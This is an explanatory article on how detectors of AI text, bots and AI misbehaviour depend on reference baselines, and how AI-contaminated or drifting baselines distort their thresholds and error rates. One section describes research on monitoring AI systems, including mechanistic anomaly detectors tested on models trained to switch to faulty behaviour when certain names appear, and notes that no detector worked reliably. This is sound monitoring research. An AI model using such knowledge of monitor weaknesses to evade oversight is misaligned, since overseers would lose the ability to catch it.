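# Detecting bots, AI text and AI misbehaviour when the human baseline fills with AI output

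## How detectors use reference data

Many programs that look for AI-written text, automated web traffic or misbehaving AI systems compare new activity with a sample of ordinary activity, called reference data or a baseline. The sample might be essays written before chatbots were common, a month of visits to an online shop, or the past behaviour of an AI model that its operators trust. The program flags activity that differs too much from the sample.

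People were detecting anomalies by comparing them with normal data long before generative AI. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea's first formal definitions to the nineteenth century and lists uses such as detecting card fraud, damaged machinery and disease outbreaks. The method is useful when nobody can say in advance what form an anomaly will take, because engineers can then describe only what is normal. But its results depend on the sample of normal data. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI output has spread into the places where engineers collect examples of human activity, and people themselves have begun to write and work differently, so a detector can make mistakes even if its code has no faults.

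### From scores to a threshold

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Formally, suppose normal items follow a probability distribution with density p(x), which is high where normal items are common and low where they are rare. An item x is an anomaly if p(x) is at or below some small cut-off. Nobody knows p for human prose or shoppers' habits, so designers estimate it from reference data, or skip the density and build a score that rises as items look less normal. The negative logarithm of p(x) is also such a score, and only the ranking of items by score matters for what follows.

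The operator of a detector collects reference data and scores each item. The operator then picks a threshold that only a small, chosen share of those items exceed, and flags any new item that scores above it.

Take 1,000 texts that people certainly wrote, and a program that gives higher scores to texts that look more like AI output. The operator will accept a false accusation against one human text in a hundred. Sorting the 1,000 scores and flagging every new text that scores above the tenth highest achieves this. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, set out the formal version. With n reference items, they compute for each new item

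p-value = (1 + number of reference items scoring at least as high) / (1 + n)

and flag the item if this value is at or below the chosen level. A new text with nine reference texts at or above it gets 10/1,001, just under 1%, and the detector flags it. With ten such texts the value is 11/1,001 and the new text passes. If the human texts, old and new, are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance of flagging a new human text is at most 1%. This holds however poor the score is. A score that carried no information would keep the promise too, and would catch about 1% of AI texts.

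The smallest value the formula can give is 1/(n + 1), so 50 reference texts are too few for a 1% threshold. Even with enough texts, the 1% is an average over possible samples. With 1,000 texts, the true rate for any one threshold will usually lie between 0.5% and 1.7%. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a study of detection on short passages, reports this kind of spread in practice. Over 300 random redraws of the data, thresholds aimed at 5% mostly produced rates between 3.6% and 6.7% for one common score on ten-token texts (a token is a word or part of one).

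*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that estimates whether a document's ideas, as opposed to its wording, came from an AI. The researchers set its threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of about 80,000 documents labelled human. That threshold was an estimated AI probability of 86.3%, well above the 50% that a layperson might assume.

### What the error rates measure

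The false alarm rate, also called the false positive rate or type I error, is the share of normal items that a detector wrongly flags. The detection rate, also called recall, power or the true positive rate, is the share of target items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so each is hard to interpret without the other.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of normal items that the detector correctly lets through. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that measures how much earlier context raises a language model's predicted probability for each token, compared with the rise expected under the model's own predictions. On one test collection, it caught 80.25% of AI texts at a false alarm rate of 5%, so its balanced accuracy was the average of 80.25% and 95%, or about 87.6%. Plain accuracy is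 a bad substitute when targets are rare. If one item in a hundred is a target, a detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Tang and colleagues also report an AUROC of 94.18% on the same collection. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, and it needs no threshold. A detector with an AUROC of 94% can therefore still miss a fifth of AI texts at a tolerable false alarm rate.

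The chance that a flagged item is a target depends on how common targets are, so none of these measures gives it. Suppose a detector has a 1% false alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, and 100 of 10,000 incoming texts are AI-written. It will flag 80 AI texts and 99 human ones, so most of its flags will be wrong. If 5,000 of the 10,000 are AI-written, it will flag 4,000 correctly and 50 wrongly.

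### Anomaly detectors and classifiers

The program that produces the score can be an anomaly detector or a classifier. An anomaly detector learns only what is normal and scores each new item by its distance from that. A classifier learns from labelled examples of both classes, such as human and AI, to find the boundary that best separates them.

Classifiers generally do better on targets that resemble their training examples than on those that don't. Ruff and colleagues point out that anything not normal is by definition an anomaly, so labelled anomalies are rarely representative of all those that might turn up. An anomaly detector doesn't rely on labelled examples of its targets, but it will flag a harmless oddity as readily as a real target.

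A classifier needs AI examples for training, but its operator can set the threshold for a given false alarm rate from human texts alone, as Rajendhran and colleagues did. Both designs therefore depend on reference data. If the classifier is also trained on human examples, it depends on reference data for both training and the threshold.

A detector's designer chooses which class counts as normal. Most detectors treat human writing as normal, but *Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) treats AI text as normal instead. It argues that human writing is too varied for any sample to represent, whereas the output of a few language models is tightly clustered. In one version of the method, a neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, and training pulls the AI texts towards a common centre. The detector labels a text as human if it lands far from that centre. On one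 dataset, the average distance between human texts was 0.47, compared with 0.30 between AI texts, which supports the paper's premise. This approach still depends on reference data, since someone must maintain a representative sample of AI output as the models change.

Commercial products often combine the two designs. Cloudflare filters traffic for many websites. Its *Bot management* documentation describes a machine-learning engine that makes most of the decisions and an optional anomaly detector that compares requests with a baseline of one site's traffic. Cloudflare is retiring the anomaly detector in favour of newer behavioural detections. Every request receives a score from 1 to 99, with low scores being suspicious, and customers commonly treat anything below 30 as a bot.

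### Text, traffic and AI behaviour

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) trained classifiers to detect AI-written text. They took abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published between 2009 and 2018, had 23 versions of large language models rewrite 4,000 of them, and trained the classifiers on the pairs. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores for abstracts from other papers of the same years, which were not in the training data. This gives a 1% false alarm rate on scientific prose of that period.

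Cloudflare's *Building unique, per-customer defenses against advanced bot threats in the AI era* (2025) describes the company's newer behavioural system for detecting automated visitors, which builds a separate picture of normal activity for each website. On a shopping site, people browse categories, look at products, fill a cart and go to the checkout. A visitor that opens every product page in alphabetical order at machine speed and never uses the cart stands out, even though each request looks innocent on its own. On a gaming site, rapid calls are ordinary, and the anomaly is a user who makes slow, methodical requests to copy the whole leaderboard.

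The third use is monitoring AI systems themselves. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for checking AI agents from their activity records, also describes anomaly detection as finding departures from normal or expected behaviour. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors on language models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another. As reference data, the detectors received the models' internal activations, the numbers that pass between layers, only from easy questions with names from the correct-answer group. One version scored each new case by its distance from the average of these trusted activations, adjusted for their usual variation in each direction. Some detectors separated the two behaviours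 well on some tasks, but none did so across all models and tasks.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use a different score in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, but they state explicitly that the trusted examples define the normal behaviour against which the detector looks for anomalies. The system has no other definition of normal behaviour.

### Clean data and a stable world

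All three uses assume that the reference data are clean, meaning they contain none of what the detector is supposed to find, and that normal activity today resembles those data.

Specialists have long known that reference data may not be clean. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, write that the assumption of clean data rarely holds in practice, because nobody knows the anomalies beforehand. Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, say the same of security systems, and *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) finds that most evaluations in its field assume clean training data. For text, the label "human" may be a guess. Rajendhran and colleagues took their labels from Pangram, a commercial AI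 detector, so any AI text that Pangram missed could have entered their human sample. They were aware of this, and also measured false alarms on 10,000 web documents collected before ChatGPT's release.

Reference texts can differ from the texts being tested even when every reference text is human and no time has passed. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms on 200-token texts gave 29% on ten-token texts with Binoculars, a widely used detector, and 1% with a simpler score. The difference in length was enough to cause both changes. Tang and colleagues found a smaller change when they applied a 5% threshold from one collection to others, where the highest false alarm rate was 6.95%.

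It is easier to keep reference data either free of machine output or up to date than to do both. A frozen reference stays fixed at one date. Nakajima and Mizuno's abstracts from 2009 to 2018, for example, are very unlikely to contain chatbot prose, but they will resemble current writing less every year. A rolling reference is continually updated with recent activity. Cloudflare chose this for its per-site baselines so that they would adjust to the seasons and to surges of visitors after marketing campaigns. The company's earlier account of anomaly detection calls legitimate traffic a "healthy baseline", but a rolling record of a site's visitors is healthy only to the extent that someone has already filtered out the bots.

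### Contamination, drift and a change of majority

Reference data is contaminated when it contains what the detector is meant to find. Ruff and colleagues write the contaminated data as a mixture, (1 − η)P⁺ + ηP⁻, where P⁺ is the distribution of normal items, P⁻ that of anomalies, and η the contaminated share. Contamination usually makes the detector too lenient, because AI texts in a "human" sample tend to get the highest scores and so push the threshold up. If 50 of the 1,000 texts in the earlier example were AI-written, even a detector that scored every AI text above every human one would catch only about a fifth of new AI texts. Bashari and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate falls below the intended level under such conditions. It can rise instead if the hidden anomalies score lower than normal items. Deleting the highest-scoring reference items is risky, because it also removes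 unusual but genuine ones and so makes the detector too strict.

Drift is change over time in how people or AI systems write or behave. A person who has picked up phrases common in chatbot output may now score above a threshold set on prose from 2015, which raises the false alarm rate even though the reference data are uncontaminated. Ruff and colleagues distinguish an anomaly, which comes from a different process, from a novelty, which comes from a new region of an evolving normal distribution. They add that the methods for finding the two are essentially the same. The score measures distance from the reference data and doesn't show the cause. Drift among AI systems instead lowers the detection rate of classifiers. Nakajima and Mizuno's classifiers caught over 99% of rewrites just before one change of model generation and 3.8% just after it.

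The remaining failure occurs when the supposed anomaly becomes the majority. Many anomaly detectors learn from unlabelled data and assume that most of it is normal. Ruff and colleagues describe their task as learning "a valid model of the majority of data points". If most of a site's visitors are bots, a detector that models the majority accurately will treat humans as outliers, and cleaning the data by removing outliers would remove the humans. Patra and Ben Taieb note that methods for coping with contamination typically assume a low proportion of anomalies, and that studies usually test shares between 0% and 20%. This research therefore offers little guidance for a web page or comment section that is mostly AI output.

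Some detectors are more exposed to this reversal than others. If a detector's threshold is set on a separate sample of known human texts, its false alarm and detection rates stay the same whether AI output makes up 1% or 90% of incoming texts, provided that the texts within each class stay the same. If the threshold comes from a rolling reference that draws on unlabelled traffic, both rates can change as the share of AI output changes.

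## How much AI output and AI wording reference data now contain

An engineer who wants current examples of human writing will probably take them from the web or recent publications. Three large measurements from 2026 suggest how much AI text these sources contain, with headline figures of about 10%, 35% and 50%. The figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. All three measurements rely on detectors whose false alarm rates nobody can check on current text. Counts of individual words, which avoid part of this problem, suggest that people's own vocabulary has moved towards that of chatbots, though apparently much less than the vocabulary of published text has.

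### Three estimates of AI text on the web

The largest sample comes from the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes roughly monthly snapshots of the public web. They drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored all 490,000 pages from 0 (human) to 1 (AI) with Open Pangram, a freely available model from the company behind the Pangram detector. They flagged every page that scored 0.2 or more, so their total includes pages that a person wrote and an AI substantially edited. In the July 2026 snapshot, they flagged 10% of pages. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, they flagged 35%.

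In 2026 the share was 9.35% for .com addresses, 4.59% for .org, 1.03% for .edu and 0.76% for .gov. The .edu and .gov figures are hard to tell apart from detector error. The .gov figure represents about five pages out of only 669, and the detector had already flagged 0.64% of .edu pages in the second half of 2022.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, studied newly archived websites instead. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed to sample 10,000 addresses that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had saved for the first time, with no more than one address per host. They took the earliest saved copy of each page, extracted its longest paragraph and discarded the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. Pangram's commercial detector classified about 35% of the pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up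 from roughly zero before ChatGPT. The researchers chose Pangram after comparing four detectors on small test sets of 20 human and 20 AI texts in each length band. Pangram gave them a grant to cover the use of its software, but they say they applied for it only after choosing the detector and that the company had no role in the study.

The highest estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite that covers only articles. Graphite selected 55,400 English-language articles and listicles from Common Crawl, each at least 100 words long and dated between January 2020 and March 2026. It averaged the results of three commercial detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero. The share of new articles that were mainly AI-generated reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years. The share has hardly changed since,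 at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

### Why the figures differ

Pew Research Center's two figures differ because of the age of the pages. A web archive holds many pages that people wrote before chatbots existed. If the detector flags 1% of older pages and 35% of newer ones, it will flag 10% of a sample in which about a quarter of the pages are newer. The real mix is uncertain because only 10% to 15% of the pages have a publication date in their code, and Pew cautions that these are not a random subset of the web.

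Pew describes its 35% as broadly in line with the result of Dolezal and colleagues, but the match is partly a coincidence. Pew pooled everything dated between December 2022 and July 2026, including the early months when AI text was still rare. Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers pages the archive first saved around mid-2025. Some of those pages may have been online for years before the archive found them, which would lower the estimate. The limit of one address per host also gives a new one-page site as much weight as a large newspaper.

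Graphite studied only articles, leaving out pages such as shop listings and forum threads. Companies publish articles to attract visitors from search engines, and Graphite notes that AI saves them the hundreds of dollars a human writer might charge. It isn't surprising that this part of the web has the highest share of AI text.

The share of AI text in a detector's reference data therefore depends on where the data come from. A random sample of the web might be about a tenth AI text. A rolling reference set of recent articles might be half AI text, far above the 20% maximum tested in most experiments on contaminated reference data.

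### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The false alarm rates for these estimates come only from text that predates ChatGPT. Graphite ran its three detectors on 15,700 articles from January 2020 to November 2022, which it reasoned were almost certainly written by people, and got false alarm rates between 1.4% and 1.8%. Open Pangram flagged roughly 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, and Pew likewise treats most of those flags as mistakes. Nobody can repeat the check on a random sample of articles from 2026, because that would require knowing which of them people wrote.

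Research on scientific papers has the same problem. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, estimated AI-style writing using 7,200 abstracts from 2020 and 2021. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, turn each abstract into notes and then write a new abstract from the notes alone. Neither the human abstracts nor the AI versions in this fixed reference set represent writing in 2026.

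If the error rates are known, correcting for them is simple. The detector flags some AI pages correctly and some human pages wrongly, so

observed share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

and rearranging gives

true share = (observed share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

Open Pangram flagged 9.35% of .com pages in 2026 and 1.07% in the second half of 2022. The 2022 figure can serve as the false alarm rate. Assuming the detector catches 95% of AI pages, the true share in 2026 is (9.35 − 1.07) / (95 − 1.07), or 8.8%. If people now write more like chatbots and the false alarm rate has risen to 3%, the true share is (9.35 − 3) / (95 − 3), or 6.9%. The observed share is consistent with both estimates, and a false alarm rate from 2022 can't show which is right.

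The table applies the formula to the Pew and Graphite results. Graphite's measured false alarm rate of 1.7% is the average over its three detectors.

| Assumed error rates | Bestvater and colleagues: .com pages, 9.35% flagged | Graphite: new articles, 49.9% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms as measured before ChatGPT, detection 95% | 8.8% | 51.7% |
| False alarms 3%, detection 95% | 6.9% | 51.0% |
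| False alarms as measured before ChatGPT, detection 80% | 10.5% | 61.6% |

False alarms matter most where AI text is rare, and missed detections matter most where it is common. Graphite had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each, and the detectors missed between 0.1% and 2% of them on average. Graphite did not test articles that an AI drafted and a person then rewrote, which are probably harder to catch.

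This leaves some doubt about the plateau. Graphite attributes it to publishers holding back after finding that AI articles do badly in search results. But the flagged share would also stay level if AI articles kept spreading while a larger proportion of them escaped detection. A fall in the detection rate from 95% to 80% would hide a rise in the actual share of AI articles from 52% to 62%.

Overall shares are also more reliable than verdicts on single pages. The Pew researchers ran 62,370 of their pages through Pangram's commercial detector too, and the two models agreed on 96% of them. Both models label most pages human, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the two models flagged equal numbers of pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 5%, and that the other also flagged only about three in five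 of those. An engineer removing AI pages from a reference sample would therefore get a noticeably different sample depending on which model they used.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram on 642 published abstracts and AI versions of them produced by Gemini 3 Flash. Pangram separated the AI versions from the originals with an AUROC of 0.98 for abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but only 0.91 for those from 2023 to 2025. The researchers point out that nobody knows how much AI went into the recent originals. If about 15% of them were already AI text and scored just like the new AI versions, that would account for the whole drop. A change in how unaided authors write could also have caused it.

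### Changing vocabulary in scientific papers

Researchers can count words to look for changes in writing without using a detector. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted a method epidemiologists used to estimate deaths from COVID-19. They took 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and extended each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how many abstracts would contain it in 2024. A word's excess use is the difference between its actual and predicted frequency.

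"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted, and the more common word "potential" appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts. The researchers counted 454 words with unusually high excess use in 2024, compared with 190 at the height of the pandemic in 2021. The pandemic brought words for new subject matter, such as "remdesivir", whereas the 2024 words were almost all style words, most of them verbs and adjectives.

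The researchers grouped these words to estimate how many abstracts had gone through a language model. The share of abstracts with at least one of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", was 13.4 percentage points higher than predicted. For a separate group of 291 rarer words, the difference was 13.6 points. The researchers concluded that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024. The estimate was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia, about 20% for papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan, and 41% for computational papers from China.

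This method needs no labelled AI text, which removes one source of error, but it still depends on a reference from before ChatGPT. The 13.5% figure is a minimum only if all the extra words came from AI tools. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people used a language model or just picked up words that such models overuse. They expect the second effect to be much smaller and slower, but did not measure it.

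Other databases show the same surge. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) tracked 12 such words across six of them and found that between 2022 and 2024 "delve" rose by 1,500%, "underscore" by 1,000% and "intricate" by 700%.

Some of these words then became less common. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million preprints from 2018 to 2024. In March and April 2024, several research groups publicised words that ChatGPT overuses, including "intricate", "pivotal", "realm" and "showcasing". Use of these words began to fall that April. ChatGPT also overuses "significant" and "additionally", but these words are ordinary enough to attract little suspicion, and their use kept rising. Use of "is" and "are", which ChatGPT uses less than people do, kept declining.

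Geng and Trotta think that authors kept using AI but removed words that might reveal it. Other researchers had attributed the fall in "delve" to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta reply that the fall started too early for that. Their evidence is a correlation in time, and they say that questionnaires would be needed to establish the cause. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) supports part of their account, since it reports that overall signs of AI use kept growing through 2024 even as authors dropped the best-known words.

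Use of "delve" has continued to fall, according to TechRadar's *'The disguise becomes part of the answer key'*, which reports on a 2026 study by the computational linguist Fırat Mıhcı. Among 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026, the word appeared in 2.75% of those from 2024 but only 0.12% of those from the first part of 2026. After late 2022, AI-associated words as a group rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words in computational linguistics and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience. The rise in mathematics, from 0.9 to 1.3, was small enough to be chance.

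The mathematics result counts against a general shift in academic English. It doesn't show whether computational linguists used chatbots more or picked up more chatbot wording, since both are likely in that field. Mıhcı argues that once editors publish reworded AI text under a person's name, later detectors will learn to classify it as human. He founded the company HumanizeMy.ai, so he may have a commercial interest in the claim that detectors are unreliable.

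Vocabulary can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, notes that word counts also follow topics and fashions, and that a change in who writes can look like a change in how people write. It also notes that a list of AI-typical words that works for one year is soon out of date. Pew's data illustrate this on the wider web. Among pages from after ChatGPT's release, the frequency of 27 AI-typical words and phrases doubled between early 2023 and early 2024, then levelled off. Em dashes stayed near their 2023 level until the end of 2024, then roughly doubled by 2026.

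### AI-favoured words in speech

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing of how much AI wording people have absorbed, because they can paste AI text into a document. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found an early sign of change in about 1,000 machine-learning conference talks, where words such as "significant" had become more frequent. But speakers often write out conference talks in advance, possibly with AI help.

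Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared about 11 million words from conversational science and technology podcasts recorded before 2022 with about 11 million from 2023 to 2025. For each podcast, they used the same number of episodes from each period. Twenty words that AI models overuse occurred in the recordings, and their use rose by a weighted average of about 23%. The use of 87 synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve", rose by about 3%, which could be chance.

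Among individual words, "surpass" and "boast" more than doubled in frequency, while "realm" and "crucial" declined. "Delve" rose by 47%, but only from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, too few to be sure of a real change. The researchers do not settle on a cause. Some of these words were already becoming more popular before ChatGPT, and the rise in "align" may come from people talking about aligning AI with human values.

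Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, address that objection with a much larger collection, since extended to April 2026. It contains 737,083 hours of podcast conversation that a trained audio classifier judged to be spontaneous. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they found a weighted combination of other words whose use had tracked that word's use before ChatGPT's release. They excluded close synonyms and words that ChatGPT strongly favours or avoids. They then used the combination to predict how often people would have used the favoured word without ChatGPT.

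In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above this prediction between 13 and 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. Its use did not rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. The researchers also repeated the analysis for 28 earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had come out then, and found almost no change on average. A trend already under way should have appeared in those tests.

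They then tested directly whether people pick up a chatbot's words. In a preregistered experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

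Because the researchers assigned the words at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. The experiment lasted one session, though, and tested synonyms the participants already knew. It shows that people can absorb a chatbot's wording without noticing, but not how long the effect lasts or how much it carries over into their writing.

### Pasting, editing and absorbing

Each of these behaviours affects a different term of the correction formula. When people paste AI text, the true share of AI text rises. If they edit it first, the detection rate is likely to fall. When they pick up AI wording and use it in their own unaided writing, the false alarm rate may rise.

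Detectors offer some evidence of whether people paste AI text unchanged or edit it. In Graphite's sample, Pangram found AI-assisted passages in only 1.9% of articles, and GPTZero labelled 6.4% as mixed. If those labels are right, most AI articles online have had little human editing. But Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* cautions that people use AI for outlining, drafting and rewriting, which blurs the categories, and a detector may label a heavily edited draft as human.

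Word counts can't distinguish between pasting, editing and imitating AI text. The sudden drop in publicised words does suggest that writers were editing, or at least choosing among outputs, because habits absorbed without noticing would be unlikely to disappear within weeks. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes research by Mak and Walasek on 4,820 student reports from 2016 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the reports changed in vocabulary and formality and became more positive in tone. Several of the same changes appeared when GPT rewrote older reports. Any of the three behaviours could have produced this pattern.

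Only the speech studies come close to isolating absorption, and they suggest that it explains a small part of the change in writing. "Delves" appeared in biomedical abstracts at 28 times the predicted rate, while "delve" rose by less than 50% in podcasts. Anderson and colleagues infer from the same contrast between speech and writing that people using AI tools caused most of the rise in written text. The comparison is rough, because podcast guests and biomedical researchers are different people and "delve" is more common in formal prose. Anderson and colleagues say that to measure absorption properly, researchers would have to follow individuals over time and record their exposure to AI text, use of AI and choice of words.

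Spoken use of AI-favoured words can also fall. Yakura and colleagues found that "delve" peaked in podcasts around mid-2024 and later fell to about 15% below its predicted level in science and technology shows, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed high. By then the press had made "delve" notorious, and OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped overusing it. Speakers may have been avoiding the word or hearing it less.

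## What contaminated or outdated reference data do to a detector

A simple example shows roughly how much AI text in the reference data, or a change in human writing, can harm a detector. Suppose the detector gives every text a score. Human scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). AI scores follow N(3,1), so they are usually higher. The operator picks the threshold that flags 1% of the reference data.

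If the reference data are all human-written, the threshold is 2.33, and the detector flags 1% of human texts and 75% of AI texts.

### AI output in the reference data

Now suppose that 10% of the reference texts are AI output that someone has labelled human. These texts crowd the top of the score range, so the threshold has to rise until only 1% of the whole sample lies above it. The new threshold t solves

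0.9 × P(human score > t) + 0.1 × P(AI score > t) = 0.01

which gives t ≈ 4.28. The detection rate falls from 75% to 10%. The false alarm rate falls too, to about one in 100,000, so an operator who judges the detector by complaints from wrongly accused people would think it had improved.

| AI share of reference data | Threshold | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Upper limit on detection rate |
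|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.33 | 1% | 75% | none |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.38% | 63% | 100% |
| 2% | 3.11 | 0.09% | 45% | 50% |
| 5% | 3.85 | 0.006% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 4.28 | 0.001% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.05 | under 0.0001% | 2% | 2% |

The last column follows from a bound that holds for any detector. Let H and A be the distributions of human and AI texts, ε the AI share of the reference data, and F the set of texts that the detector flags. The flagged share of the reference data is then

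α = (1 − ε) × H(F) + ε × A(F)

where H(F) is the false alarm rate and A(F) the detection rate. Since H(F) can't be negative, α is at least ε × A(F), and therefore

detection rate ≤ α / ε.

The proof holds for a score of any quality and doesn't depend on the bell curves. Even a score that separated the two classes perfectly would only match the limit, not beat it. If half the reference sample is AI text, an operator who wants to catch 75% of AI texts has to flag at least 37.5% of the sample.

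The bound applies only if the AI output in the reference data resembles the output the detector is looking for. Suppose the hidden 10% are edited AI texts whose scores follow N(2,1). The threshold then rises only to 3.31, and the detector still catches 38% of unedited AI texts. It catches about 10% of the edited ones, which is consistent with the bound.

Bashari and colleagues give a similar bound for false alarms. With n₀ normal items and n₁ hidden anomalies in the reference data, the false alarm rate is at most

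α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − G)

where G is the expected share of the hidden anomalies that score no higher than the threshold. For 900 human and 100 AI texts in the example, G is about 0.9 and the formula gives 0.001%, in agreement with the table. False alarms can exceed the intended 1% only if more than 99% of the hidden anomalies score below the threshold, which is unlikely if the score is any good. The researchers found lower false alarm rates than intended across nine real datasets.

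### Drift among human writers

A frozen reference avoids new contamination, but people may change while the threshold stays fixed. If human scores move from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1), a threshold of 2.33 flags 3.4% of human texts instead of 1%, so 340 of every 10,000 human essays are wrongly flagged rather than 100. The detection rate is still 75%, so a test on fresh AI output would not show the problem.

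An average false alarm rate can also hide which writers are wrongly flagged most often. Suppose three quarters of writers don't change and the rest move by a full point, perhaps because they use chatbots all day. The overall rate is then 3.1%, but it is 9.2% for the writers who changed.

Recalibrating the detector on a fresh sample of texts known to be written by people would raise the threshold to 2.83 and bring false alarms back to 1%. But the detector would then catch only 57% of AI texts, because human and AI scores are closer together than before.

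Without such a sample, the operator has to choose between wrongly flagging more people and missing more AI texts. With the frozen reference, the detector still catches 75% of AI texts but wrongly flags 3.4% of people. With a rolling reference that is 10% AI text, it wrongly flags almost nobody but catches only about 10% of AI texts. A university that punishes students because of a flag should probably worry more about false accusations, while a website trying to keep out spam should probably worry more about missed AI texts.

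### What contamination leaves intact

Contamination misplaces the threshold, but it need not damage the ranking of texts. By a standard result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best possible detector ranks texts by their likelihood ratio a/h, where a and h are the probability densities of a text under A and H. An engineer with contaminated reference data can only estimate a/r, where r is the density of the mixture R = (1 − ε)H + εA. But

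a/r = 1 / ((1 − ε) × h/a + ε)

which rises whenever a/h rises. The two ratios therefore put all texts in the same order.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, apply the same fact to positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on examples of one known class and an unlabelled mixture of both classes. Their detector uses a clean sample of normal items and an unlabelled sample that may contain anomalies. They prove that, at any given false alarm rate, the best test for telling the two samples apart is also the best test for telling normal items from anomalies. This test can be found without knowing how many anomalies there are, as long as there are some.

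Contamination does reduce the contrast between the samples. Total variation distance measures how far two distributions differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Since A − R = (1 − ε)(A − H), the distance between AI texts and the reference data is

TV(A, R) = (1 − ε) × TV(A, H).

In the example, the contrast falls from 0.87 to 0.78 with 10% contamination and to 0.43 with 50%. A weaker contrast takes more data to learn. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove error guarantees for classifiers trained on contaminated data. When only one class is contaminated, the guarantees weaken by a factor of 1/(1 − ε), where ε is the contaminated share of that class.

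They also show how contamination distorts test results. If a share ε of the "human" test texts are really AI texts, then

measured AUROC = (1 − ε) × true AUROC + ε/2.

The example detector has a true AUROC of 98.3%, but a test set with 10% contamination would put it at 93.5%.

Menon and colleagues tested their theory on a standard spam dataset by flipping 20% of the labels in one class and 40% in the other before training a classifier. The classifier's balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy) on correctly labelled data rose only from 6.9% to 10.5%.

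These results apply to classifiers. An anomaly detector ranks items by how rare they are in the reference data, and contamination can reverse that ranking. Suppose the number in the example is a raw measurement of each text instead of a score. In clean reference data, a typical AI value of 3 has a density of 0.004 and an unusual human value of −2.5 has a density of 0.018, so the detector ranks the AI text as more anomalous. With 10% contamination, the densities are 0.044 and 0.016, so it ranks the human text as more anomalous.

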